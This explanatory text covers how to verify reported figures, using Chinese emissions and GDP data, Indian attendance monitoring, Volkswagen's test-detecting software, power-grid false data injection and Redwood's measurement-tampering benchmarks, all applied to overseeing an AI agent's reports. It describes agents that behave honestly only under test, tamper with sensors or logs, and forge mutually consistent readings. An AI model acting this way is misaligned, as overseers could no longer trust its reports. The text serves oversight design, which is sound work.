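Coal power plants in China also had automatic monitors that measured the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys and uploaded the readings every hour, but the plants operated these monitors themselves. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the readings with satellite measurements before and after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions.

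A satellite detects sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the researchers focused on 35 plants that made up at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 km.

| Change after July 2014 | Plants' own readings | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the limit of 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Regions with the limit of 50 | −51% | About zero |

(Karplus and colleagues calculated these changes in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the fall of 51% is about 40%.)

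In the less strict regions, the satellite recorded a smaller fall than the plants did because other sources of sulphur dioxide dilute the change, so the gap does not suggest lying. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the two falls were almost identical, at about 27%. The less strict regions therefore serve as a rough calibration. If the satellite had picked up the same proportion of the change in the strictest regions as in the less strict ones, it would have shown a fall of about 33%. It showed none, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the comparison for the strictest regions uses only 190 monthly readings.

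The gaps in the plants' data were also suspicious. Some plants reported that their pollution controls had failed and supplied no data for an average of 19 days. In the less strict regions, readings were much the same before and after such a gap. In the strictest regions, plants that had been over the new limit often reported much better compliance afterward. They might have repaired their equipment, but they might also have adjusted the monitor.

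Something other than tampering could explain the disagreement with the satellite. A plant could have shifted production to boilers that had no monitor, in which case every reading would be accurate but the total would be misleading. After the new limit took effect, about half of the hourly readings in the strictest regions exceeded it, which means many plants were openly reporting violations. They did so even though the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for breaking the limit.

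### Cameras for teachers and time stamps for nurses

Two experiments in Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, show that a lot depends on who decides what to excuse. The charity Seva Mandir did the monitoring in both.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, report that Seva Mandir gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen single-teacher village schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten counted days, plus 50 for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

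According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, heavy tape and a seal covered the buttons that set each camera's date and time, and no teacher broke a seal. If a camera failed, the teacher had to call within 48 hours and received credit only for the first day.

In the second experiment, nurses at rural health centres had to stamp a register three times a day with a password-protected machine that printed the date and time. Seva Mandir passed the records to the government, which had promised to dock the pay of any nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend any nurse who did so again (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008, *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*).

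In both experiments, the researchers measured attendance separately through surprise visits. The figures for nurses cover single-nurse centres on Mondays, when the monitoring applied.

| Share present at surprise visits | Monitored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, first 30 months | 79% | 58% |
| Teachers, fourth year | 72% | 61% |
| Nurses, May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| Nurses, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

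The early gain among nurses is imprecisely estimated, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, but it had clearly vanished by the following summer. Official records showed more days on which the nurse was exempt and more days with "machine problems", but no matching rise in absence.

An exempt day counted as a day present, so a few exemptions could remove the penalty. Suppose a nurse misses nine of her 12 monitored days in a month, or 75%, and loses pay. If her supervisor classes three of the nine as fieldwork, she has missed only six days, which is not more than half, and she loses no pay.

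Supervisors at the local health centres had to approve these exemptions. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not risen, but nurses were reporting more surveys and immunisation work in the field, which nobody could check. The supervisors refused to share their own lists of exempt days with the researchers. Nurses also discovered that they did not have to stamp while a machine was broken, and that Seva Mandir could not replace it unless they were there to meet the monitor. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. Seva Mandir later required nurses to bring a broken machine to its office and collect it within three days.

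The teachers also had some room to cheat. The researchers had both photographs and a surprise visit for 1,337 days. On 54 of them (4%), the teacher appeared in both photographs but was away when the visitor came in the middle of the day. This was much less damaging than the nurses' exemptions, which could erase whole days of absence.

The two experiments also differed in their staff. The teachers worked for Seva Mandir on short contracts, while most of the nurses were permanent government employees whose supervisors had to deal with their complaints. *Incentives Work* and *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* therefore don't prove that the rule for excuses alone made the difference. But *Deal with the Devil*, a later study of health workers in India, similarly found that officials who obtained better attendance data were reluctant to use it to enforce the rules, because they feared conflict with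 their staff. Protecting an instrument achieves little if the people who receive its readings don't want to act on them.

### Software that detected the test

A reporter can also leave the instrument alone and behave well only while it is measuring. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which had to pass a laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases in exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

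The software could tell a laboratory test from ordinary driving because tests follow a fixed routine. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice of violation, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. A car that follows a precise speed schedule while its steering wheel stays still is probably being tested in a laboratory.

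The laboratory instruments were accurate, so better seals or more secure records would not have helped. More tests of the same kind would not have helped either, just as more supervised weeks would not have corrected the workshop's calibration.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The university's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The measurements could not show whether a fault or something else caused the excess. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that the findings led the EPA and CARB, its Californian counterpart, to investigate, and that Volkswagen admitted to the software after the agencies demanded an explanation.

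An AI agent that can recognise a test could report honestly in every trial and falsely at work. As with the calibration, the overseer should therefore also test the agent in weeks it cannot tell apart from any others, using instruments that run all the time. If an agent's reports match the scale's readings during announced trials but exceed them by 20% in normal weeks, the trials are weak evidence of its honesty at work.

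### Protecting an instrument from an AI agent

An AI agent can't push cotton into a sampler unless it controls a robot or persuades a person to do it. But it works quickly with software, and three of the five places on the path from the sensor to the overseer (the transmission, the stored record and the procedure for reporting faults) may be entirely software. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own transcripts suggests that some agents will tamper with these places if they have a reason to.

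The workshop's agent should have no write access to the scale or its log, even indirectly through permission to recalibrate the scale, update its software, set its clock or restart the computer that stores the readings. The scale should send each weight directly to the overseer's system, which should accept new entries but not changes to old ones. The overseer may also want to limit what the agent can read. In the Kenyan experiment, people faked more effectively when they knew the exact formula, and an agent that sees every reading can work out which tricks change the recorded weight.

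The scale and its log also need their own credentials, which the agent's account cannot use, look up or reset. Installation and repair are risky times, as the copied keys in Xi'an show. If the agent helps to set up the scale, the overseer should change every password afterwards. The overseer should also find out who has access, because a local manager whose bonus depends on output may want a false reading that supports the agent's report.

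A seal shows whether someone has opened the scale, but it can't stop a worker from leaning on the platform. A second sensor in a different place, owned by someone else, can help with that. In China, air monitors at American diplomatic buildings provided this kind of check on the official ones. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* summarises a study that found statistically significant differences between the two sets of readings in five cities. The workshop's courier already weighs the cartons, so the overseer could ask the courier for its figures. If the two scales normally agree within 1%, a gap of 10% needs an explanation. Two scales that share a network and an administrator's password offer much less protection, because one intruder could change both.

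Finally, the overseer should treat missing data as a finding and decide in advance how to count them. A safe rule is to fill each gap with the value least favourable to the reporter, who then gains nothing by switching the instrument off. For a pollution monitor, that value is a high reading, and for the loading scale, it is zero cartons. If the scale recorded 8,500 parts and was off for the rest of the week, the overseer has confirmed only 8,500, whatever the agent says about the other 1,500.

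This rule is harsh when a scale breaks by accident. Seva Mandir softened it for the teachers by crediting them for the first day a camera was broken and replacing it quickly. The overseer could do the same, as long as neither the agent nor anyone who benefits from its reports can approve the excuse.

It also helps to record when the gaps occur. Suppose the scale is offline in two of 80 shifts with normal electricity use, but in eight of 20 shifts with low use. Accidental faults should not be 16 times as common when electricity use is low. There may be an innocent cause, such as a power cut that stops both the machines and the scale, but the overseer should look for it before accepting further fault reports.

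## Combining several indicators

The workshop's meter reading for one unsupervised week implies that it made 8,000 parts, with a typical error of 500. The scale in the loading bay records 415 kg of plastic, which at 50 g a part implies 8,300 parts, with a typical error of 400. The overseer wants to combine these into the best single estimate.

If the errors are independent, the best combination is an average in which each estimate counts in proportion to 1 ÷ *σ*², where *σ* is its typical error. Statisticians call *σ*² the variance and this method inverse-variance weighting. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂,

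combined estimate = (*x*₁ ÷ *σ*₁² + *x*₂ ÷ *σ*₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ *σ*₁² + 1 ÷ *σ*₂²)

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ *σ*₁² + 1 ÷ *σ*₂²).

The meter gets 39% of the weight and the scale 61%, so the combined estimate is

(0.39 × 8,000) + (0.61 × 8,300) = 8,183 parts.

The combined estimate has a typical error of 312, smaller than that of either indicator alone. The meter sometimes reads too high in a week when the scale reads too low, and the two errors then partly cancel.

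### Errors with a common cause

Suppose some customers order a thicker version of the part, which takes more plastic and more electricity. In weeks with many thick parts, the meter and the scale will both imply too many parts, and averaging them won't help. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the two errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always rise and fall in step. The best weight for the first indicator is then

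(*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂),

the second indicator gets the rest, and the variance of the combined estimate is

*σ*₁²*σ*₂²(1 − *ρ*²) ÷ (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂).

(For more than two indicators, the weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of every variance and every pairwise covariance *ρσ*₁*σ*₂.)

With a correlation of 0.5, the meter's weight drops to 29%. The estimate becomes 8,214 parts with a typical error of 378, only slightly below the scale's 400. With a correlation of 0.8, the meter's weight is zero, so the overseer can ignore it.

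An overseer who wrongly assumes that the indicators' errors are independent will still get a reasonable estimate. If the correlation is really 0.5, the original weights give a typical error of 381, close to the lowest possible. But the overseer will believe the typical error is 312, and may accuse the agent over a gap that occurs fairly often in weeks when the agent reports honestly.

Adding more indicators of the same kind helps little. If each has a typical error of 500 and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten indicators reduces the error to 371. Averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 354, the same as averaging two independent indicators.

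The overseer can estimate the correlation from the supervised weeks, but twelve weeks are too few for a precise estimate. If the estimate is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. So the overseer also has to consider what could make both indicators wrong at once.

Economists who doubt China's growth figures have faced this problem for 25 years, without any supervised weeks.

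### Growth without energy

In *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, Rawski (2001) compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use. Nearly all production needs energy, and officials' careers depended mainly on growth. According to official figures, the economy grew by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by 12.8%. If both figures were right, energy use per unit of output had fallen by 30% in three years. Energy use had risen during earlier periods of fast growth in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself.

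Rawski's second indicator was air travel. In 1998 Chinese airlines were offering discounts of 30 to 40%, and the incomes of their well-off customers were probably growing faster than average. Yet passenger miles on domestic routes rose by only 2.2%. Rawski took this as a generous upper limit for economic growth that year, compared with the official 7.8%. He put total growth for 1997 to 2001 between 0.4% and 11.4%, compared with the official 34.5%, though he called his figures "little more than guesses".

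The energy figures turned out to be wrong too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China* (2010) reports that officials raised the figure for 2000 by 6.3% and then by another 5.3%, after two economic censuses. If the 1997 figure had stayed the same, these revisions would have reduced the 12.8% fall to about 2%, which would still be odd in a booming economy, but much less so. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) notes that by 2008 Rawski himself was among those who considered Chinese data generally accurate.

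### The Li Keqiang index

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "for reference only". He preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. According to *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2015), he chose rail freight because the railway charges by weight and so measures it fairly accurately, and bank loans because regulators oversee them. The remark became public in 2010, according to the American Economic Association, and The Economist averaged the three figures' growth rates to create a "Li Keqiang index".

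Three separate industries keep these records, so a single false entry could not distort them all. But electricity and rail freight still share a source of error, because both depend strongly on heavy industry and China's economy was shifting towards services. A software company, for example, adds to GDP without sending goods by rail. As such companies grow, both indicators will understate economic growth even if everyone records them honestly.

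Equal weights are also arbitrary. Clark and colleagues used satellite measurements of night lights to find better ones. They used the lights as an "impartial referee" rather than adding them to the index, because China's total light swings erratically from year to year. Errors in the satellite readings come from weather and changing sensors. If these errors are unrelated to those that misreporting and poor methods cause in Chinese statistics, an indicator that moves with the lights probably does so because both follow the real economy.

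Using data from 2004 to 2013 for 27 provinces or groups of provinces, they estimated

ln(lights) = province term + year term + 0.153 × ln(electricity) + 0.035 × ln(rail freight) + 0.275 × ln(loans).

If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to these coefficients, which gives electricity 33%, rail freight 8% and loans 59%.

The new weights made a large difference to the estimate for the last quarter of 2015, when many analysts believed China's economy was collapsing. In the logarithmic rates Clark and colleagues used, official growth was 6.6%, the equally weighted index implied 6.3%, and the reweighted index implied 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.1% to 9.2%. Rail freight had fallen sharply while lending kept growing at its usual pace, so the estimate depended mostly on the relative weights of those two indicators.

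The independence assumption is doubtful for electricity, since lamps run on it. When Clark and colleagues corrected for this, loans received even more weight and estimated growth rose further. More seriously, the lights determine only the relative weights. Clark and colleagues converted the index into a growth rate by matching it to official GDP growth before 2013. If the government was exaggerating growth in those years, the 8.2% includes the same exaggeration.

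### A different referee

Fernald and colleagues judged Chinese indicators against China's imports, measured by the exports to China and Hong Kong that the United States, the euro area and Japan recorded between 2000 and 2014. Chinese officials do not control these records, and in countries with good statistics imports rise and fall closely with GDP. Starting with ten indicators, they tried all 1,023 possible combinations and reduced each to its first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the indicators' shared movement.

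For the years since 2008, the best combination was electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales. Bank lending had no statistically significant relation to imports. An analyst would thus give loans more weight than the other two Li indicators together if relying on the lights, but would leave loans out if relying on the trade records.

Clark and colleagues compared provinces with one another, while Fernald and colleagues followed the whole country over time. Their benchmarks, night lights and imports, also respond to different activity. Loans pay for buildings, which light up at night, whereas many imports go into factories. Clark and colleagues found that the mix of industries did not explain the importance of loans, but they could adjust only for three very broad sectors.

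Fernald and colleagues found that official GDP was a poor guide to the economy's ups and downs before 2008 and a better one afterwards. Their method does not estimate how much official figures overstated or understated average growth.

### Too smooth or too high

*Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?* (Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu, 2016) used surveys of household spending to check China's official growth figures. Richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food, a relationship economists call an Engel curve. If food's share falls more slowly than the reported rise in income would predict, people have probably gained less than the official figures show. Families answer these surveys about their own shopping and have no growth target to meet. Clark and colleagues summarise the result as less smooth growth between 1995 and 2011 than the official figures show. This suggests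 that the official figures exaggerate growth in bad years and understate it in good ones, so there is no single figure for the overstatement.

*Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald and Spiegel, 2019) likewise found that official growth had stayed close to a gently slowing trend since 2013, while both its index of eight other indicators and China's imports kept fluctuating. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used a broader set of indicators and estimated that growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered by about as much, though the official figures show almost none of this swing.

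Tax records, by contrast, suggest a persistent overstatement. Local governments control the budgets and promotions of local statisticians, and they have strong reasons to exaggerate growth because their superiors reward it. The National Bureau of Statistics knows this and makes its own calculation. From the mid-2000s to 2017, its figure for national GDP was on average about 5% lower than the sum of the provinces' figures.

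In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether that correction was large enough. They used revenue from value-added tax, which firms pay on roughly what GDP counts. This revenue is harder for local officials to inflate than reported output, because the tax office has to receive the money. The bureau's corrections seemed about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. Chen and colleagues estimated that growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than reported, which would make the economy roughly a tenth smaller by 2016.

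In a second method, they estimated how lights, national tax revenue, electricity, rail freight, exports and imports related to local GDP before 2008, and used that relation to predict GDP in later years. The predictions also suggested that the bureau had corrected too little, and the two methods made similar adjustments to local figures. But both methods use tax revenue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had nothing in common.

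Local falsification is well documented. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared night lights with the reported GDP of 292 Chinese cities and found that the cities overstated their growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points between 2011 and 2019. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, Li's former province, admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. China calculated local and national GDP separately until 2020, so exaggeration by cities does not prove that the national figure was too high. But the Liaoning admission suggests that tax records may also be unreliable. If local officials inflated the revenue figures that Chen and colleagues used, true growth was even lower than they estimated.

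### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Officially, China's economy grew by 5.0% in 2025, matching the government's target of about 5%. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) quotes an estimate from the Bank of Finland's research institute that is roughly one percentage point lower. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) builds its estimate from separate data on household spending, investment, government spending and trade. Capital Economics' *China Activity Monitor* builds a proxy from activity indicators.

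| Source | Period | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 2025 | 5.0% |
| Barcelona and colleagues | Late 2024 | About 5% |
| Bank of Finland, quoted by Econbrowser | 2025 | About 4% |
| Rhodium Group | 2025 | 2.5 to 3.0% |
| Capital Economics | May 2026 | About 3% |

For 2021 to 2024, Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's blog, estimated growth "moderately slower" than the official rate.

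Barcelona and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that their indicator had closely followed official growth since the start of the pandemic and concluded that recent figures did not appear to be too high. But their model takes the long-run trend from official GDP and uses the other indicators only for the movements around it. If the government overstated growth by two points every year, the model's estimates would be too high by the same amount.

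Rhodium Group disagrees with the official figures mainly about investment. Official data showed fixed-asset investment 11% lower in July to November 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The fall was already 8% in the third quarter, yet the official GDP accounts for that quarter show investment adding 0.9 percentage points to growth. The two series define investment differently, but Rhodium Group doubts that this explains the whole discrepancy. Chen and colleagues had also found that local governments exaggerated investment, and neither they nor Rhodium Group found much wrong with the household consumption figures.

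The San Francisco Fed still publishes an index, *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, based on the work of Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel. According to the tracker, activity growth in the year to the end of 2025 was 0.486 standard deviations below trend. This suggests a mildly weak year, but the tracker removes the trend from every indicator, so it can't show whether China is growing at 3% or 5%.

### Why careful studies disagree

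Some of the results are compatible because they concern different questions. Suppose true growth over three years is 8%, 4% and 6%. A government that reports 6% every year is right on average but hides the slump, while one that reports 10%, 6% and 8% shows every change but overstates growth by two points each year. So Fernald and colleagues could be right that official GDP became a better guide to the economy's ups and downs after 2008, and Chen and colleagues could be right that it became too high.

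The studies also cover different years. Rawski's figures for the late 1990s are weak evidence about 2015, and an average for 2010 to 2016 could include years when the official figure was accurate.

The meaning of the indicators has changed with the economy. In a 2017 post, Liberty Street Economics suggested that the move from heavy industry to services was an innocent reason for the fall in rail freight. Bank loans may now have a similar problem. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Chinese banks are using more of their capital to roll over old debts and less to fund productive activity. The Li Keqiang index gives a loan that keeps a bankrupt developer operating the same weight as one that funds a new factory.

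Finally, the result depends on the weights analysts choose. In the third quarter of 2015, private indices of China's growth ranged from 3% to roughly the official 6.9%, and Clark and colleagues got both 6.3% and 8.2% for the next quarter from the same three series. Their preferred weights would give a much less favourable estimate now. Loans grew by 12 to 13% a year for most of the period they studied, but by only 6.3% in the year to November 2025, according to Rhodium Group. With 59% of the weight on loans, that slowdown alone lowers the weighted average of the three growth rates by more than three and a half percentage points, compared with about two with equal weights.

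### What happens once an indicator is famous

Goodhart's law suggests that Li's three figures should have become less reliable after 2010, because journalists and banks around the world were using them to check China's reported growth, and officials who read the news knew this.

There is little evidence that officials then falsified the figures. The index dropped sharply in 2015, when officials would most have welcomed a higher reading. Inflating the figures should also have weakened their relation to outside measurements. Clark and colleagues estimated the relation between loans and lights separately for the years up to 2008 and the years from 2010, and found it much the same. Fernald and colleagues found that Chinese indicators matched foreign trade records better in the later part of their period. The data in these two studies end in 2013 and 2014, so falsification could have begun afterwards.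 Checking for it has also become harder, because trade disputes since about 2018 have made trading partners' exports a less reliable guide, according to the San Francisco Fed.

Officials also gained a reason to underreport energy use when the government set a target of using 20% less energy per unit of GDP in 2010 than in 2005. The Carnegie Endowment considers the claim to have met the target largely plausible, but such a target lets officials look good by reporting more output, less energy use, or both. A mismatch like the one Rawski found, with energy use too low for the reported growth, might then mean that the energy figure is false rather than the growth figure.

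An indicator can also disappear. Before 2007, researchers widely used detailed data from China's annual survey of industrial firms. The statistics bureau then restricted access, and after 2008 the survey no longer reported each firm's value added. These changes made checking harder, though Chen and colleagues don't show that the bureau made them for that purpose.

A well-known formula could be easier to game in the workshop than in China. Chinese officials would have had to coordinate power companies, railways and banks to keep the index high, but an AI agent that learns the overseer's formula might need only to run the heaters and add weight to the cartons.

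### Choosing the indicators and their weights

The overseer should choose indicators by asking what would make each one wrong. Thicker parts distort both the meter and scale readings, so a second electricity meter or scale would add little. Customer payments can mislead for other reasons, such as late invoices and discounts, so they may improve the combined estimate more than a second scale would, even if they are less precise. Keeping the records with different organisations protects against tampering, but as the Li Keqiang index shows, it does not make the errors independent.

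The inverse-variance formula accounts only for unintentional errors. If an indicator is precise but easy to fake, the overseer should give it less weight than the formula suggests, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. None of these weights protects against an agent that fakes every indicator consistently.

The overseer should also fix the weights before seeing the week's readings. Suppose the agent reports 9,400 parts, while the meter implies 8,000, the scale 8,300 and the payments 9,400. An overseer who wants to avoid a dispute can find a reason to trust the payments most, and one who already suspects the agent can find a reason to trust the meter. An agent that prepares the overseer's weekly summary could also favour the payments because they support its report.

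Fernald and colleagues showed that elaborate weights can also mislead an honest analyst. They fitted several formulas to data up to 2012 and then tested them on the next two years, comparing typical errors in predicting China's imports:

| Formula | Error up to 2012 | Error in 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weight for each of ten indicators | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Ten indicators reduced to one common factor | 0.70 | 0.52 |
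| Li's three indicators reduced to one common factor | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The formula with ten separate weights made the worst predictions, even though it fitted the earlier years best, because its weights had been fitted to chance variation in those years. Twelve supervised weeks in a workshop would be far too few to estimate ten weights.

The overseer also benefits from keeping one indicator out of the formula and secret from the agent. In the workshop, this could be the heat that the moulding machines give off into their cooling water. Suppose that for 30 weeks, the output estimated from this heat is usually within 400 parts of the combined estimate. If the agent then gains access to the formula and the combined estimate rises 1,500 parts above the heat-based one for three weeks in a row, the overseer has good reason to inspect. A new mould that runs cooler could cause the same gap, so the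 overseer should rule that out first.

Confronting the agent with the heat readings would reveal the indicator, so the overseer should try to confirm a discrepancy with other evidence and cite that instead. A firm with hundreds of workshops could keep different indicators in reserve at different sites, so that disclosing one would leave the others usable.

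## When all the indicators agree and the claim is still false

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates machinery that can stop a thief in complicated ways, while the diamond's owner watches through a camera.

The system searches through many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Suppose one sequence stops the thief, and another lets the thief leave with the diamond but makes the camera show a diamond anyway. The two videos look the same and get the same rating, so the system may pick either sequence, even if nothing in it aims to deceive anyone.

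The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a system that can carry out sufficiently complex plans might defeat all the cameras at once. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

When an overseer compares an agent's report with several indicators, their agreement proves nothing if the agent can make every indicator fit the report. Research on power grids shows how many readings the agent must be unable to manipulate for the check to work.

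### False readings that fit a possible state

Power grid operators can't directly observe everything they need to know, so they estimate the unknown quantities from meters around the network. They have more meters than unknowns, which lets them check whether the readings are consistent with each other. Engineers had long used this check to find faulty meters and assumed it would also expose deliberate falsification. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that falsified readings can pass this check.

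In the simplified model they used, the readings *z* depend on the unknown state *x* through

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *H* is a table of how much each reading changes when each unknown changes, and *e* is measurement error. The operators find the state *x̂* that fits the readings best and calculate what is left over, *z* − *Hx̂*. If the leftover is too large, they conclude that some readings are bad.

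Now suppose someone changes the readings by exactly the amounts by which they would have changed if the state had moved by *c*. These amounts are *Hc*. The best estimate then also moves by *c*, and the leftover is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

the same as before. If the true readings would have passed the check, the false ones will pass too.

Suppose the agent in the workshop makes 6,000 parts. The meter shows 1,720 kWh, which implies 6,100 parts, and the scale shows 298 kg, which implies 5,960. The two estimates differ by 140 parts because of ordinary measurement error. If the agent adds 800 kWh to the meter reading and 200 kg to the scale reading, the estimates rise to 10,100 and 9,960 parts, which still differ by 140. A more sensitive consistency check would not help, because it would reject the true readings just as often.

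Liu and colleagues also showed that, with *m* readings and *n* unknowns, anyone who controls at least *m* − *n* + 1 readings can always construct such a fake. An overseer therefore has to protect at least *n* readings, and the protected readings must together determine every unknown. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting such a set is both necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient because any false state will contradict at least one protected reading.

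The number of unprotected readings matters much less. One of the standard test grids that Liu and colleagues simulated has 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, so its operators would have to protect at least 299 meters, or 27%. Without protection, an attacker who controlled four well-chosen meters could produce a false state that passed the check. An attacker with access to a random selection of meters would have needed 30 to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. In both cases, the attacker would also need to know how the grid is laid out, which power companies usually keep secret.

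Most proposed defences assume that operators can protect some meters completely. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, consider this unrealistic. In their model, a meter's security depends on how much the defender spends on it, and they look for the cheapest adequate defence.

### One protected reading in the workshop

Ignoring measurement error, the workshop's true readings for 6,000 parts are 1,700 kWh and 300 kg. After the agent changes them to 2,500 kWh and 500 kg, the altered readings agree with each other and with its report of 10,000 parts.

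The number of parts is the only unknown here, so one protected reading is enough. If the agent can't alter the meter, the meter still shows 1,700 kWh, which implies 6,000 parts, and the report is false whatever the scale shows. A protected scale would work equally well. A reading is *protected* only if nothing except making parts can change it, so the power company's meter doesn't qualify while the agent can run the heaters.

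The overseer may also have overlooked an unknown, such as how many finished parts were already in stock. If there were 4,000, and the agent makes 6,000 more and ships all 10,000, a protected scale correctly shows 500 kg, and the agent can raise an unprotected meter reading to match. The scale measures only the sum of two unknowns, the parts made and the parts taken from stock, so a second protected scale wouldn't help. A protected meter would show how many parts the agent made and, combined with the scale, how many came from stock.

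### Recorded readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by making them run outside their normal range. Meanwhile, it fed the plant's monitoring system readings recorded during normal operation. Recordings like these easily pass a consistency check because the readings were accurate when recorded.

An overseer can make replaying old readings harder by changing something at random and checking that the readings respond. In the workshop, they could have a courier put a 20 kg test weight on the scale at an unannounced time, which a recording from last week would not show. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) applies a similar idea to the radiation detectors that nuclear inspectors use. The inspector runs a detector at many random combinations of settings and uses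 the resulting series of measurements as its signature. The paper compares signatures between separate detectors of the same type, so one unit can reveal tampering with another. This is difficult because manufacturing differences and wear also change the measurements.

### Looking for tampering inside a model

Christiano and colleagues suggest also getting evidence from the vault's AI system. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the system must represent the tampering in some form. They want to train the system to answer questions about what it represents, such as whether the diamond is still there.

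People can supply correct answers only in easy cases. In those cases, a system that reports what it has worked out gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, so both would do equally well in training. They would give different answers when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned this into a machine-learning test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each of their datasets has a *trusted set* of easy cases, where every reading matches the truth, and an *untrusted set* of harder cases, where some may not. A detector can learn from the readings in both sets but is never given the true outcomes in the untrusted set. It then has to separate *real positives* from *fake positives*. All the readings are good in both, but the outcome happened only in the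 real positives.

| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a list after a short program has run | The list's highest shine and hardness values, and its printed contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and an analysis of transactions |
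| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Three features of the edited text, which other edits can also produce |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | The results of five to ten tests |

In one diamond program, the code removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and changes the functions that report the list's shine and contents. All three readings then indicate a diamond. In this dataset's untrusted training data, 40% of cases were real positives and 10% were fake positives.

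Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the readings, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity using *probes*, simple classifiers that take this activity as input. The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on cases where some readings are good and others bad, probably because an attempt to tamper with them partly failed. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that had falsified every reading.

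A second technique trained a probe to distinguish good readings in the trusted set from those in the untrusted set, on the assumption that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. A third technique first erased the model's internal signal for "all readings are good", so that the probe had to find a different signal. The fourth retrained the model's overall prediction without the untrusted cases in which all readings were good.

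The scores are again AUROCs, here measuring how well each method ranks real positives above fake ones. For one model on the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the strangeness probe 0.91 and the retraining method 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that several almost matched it.

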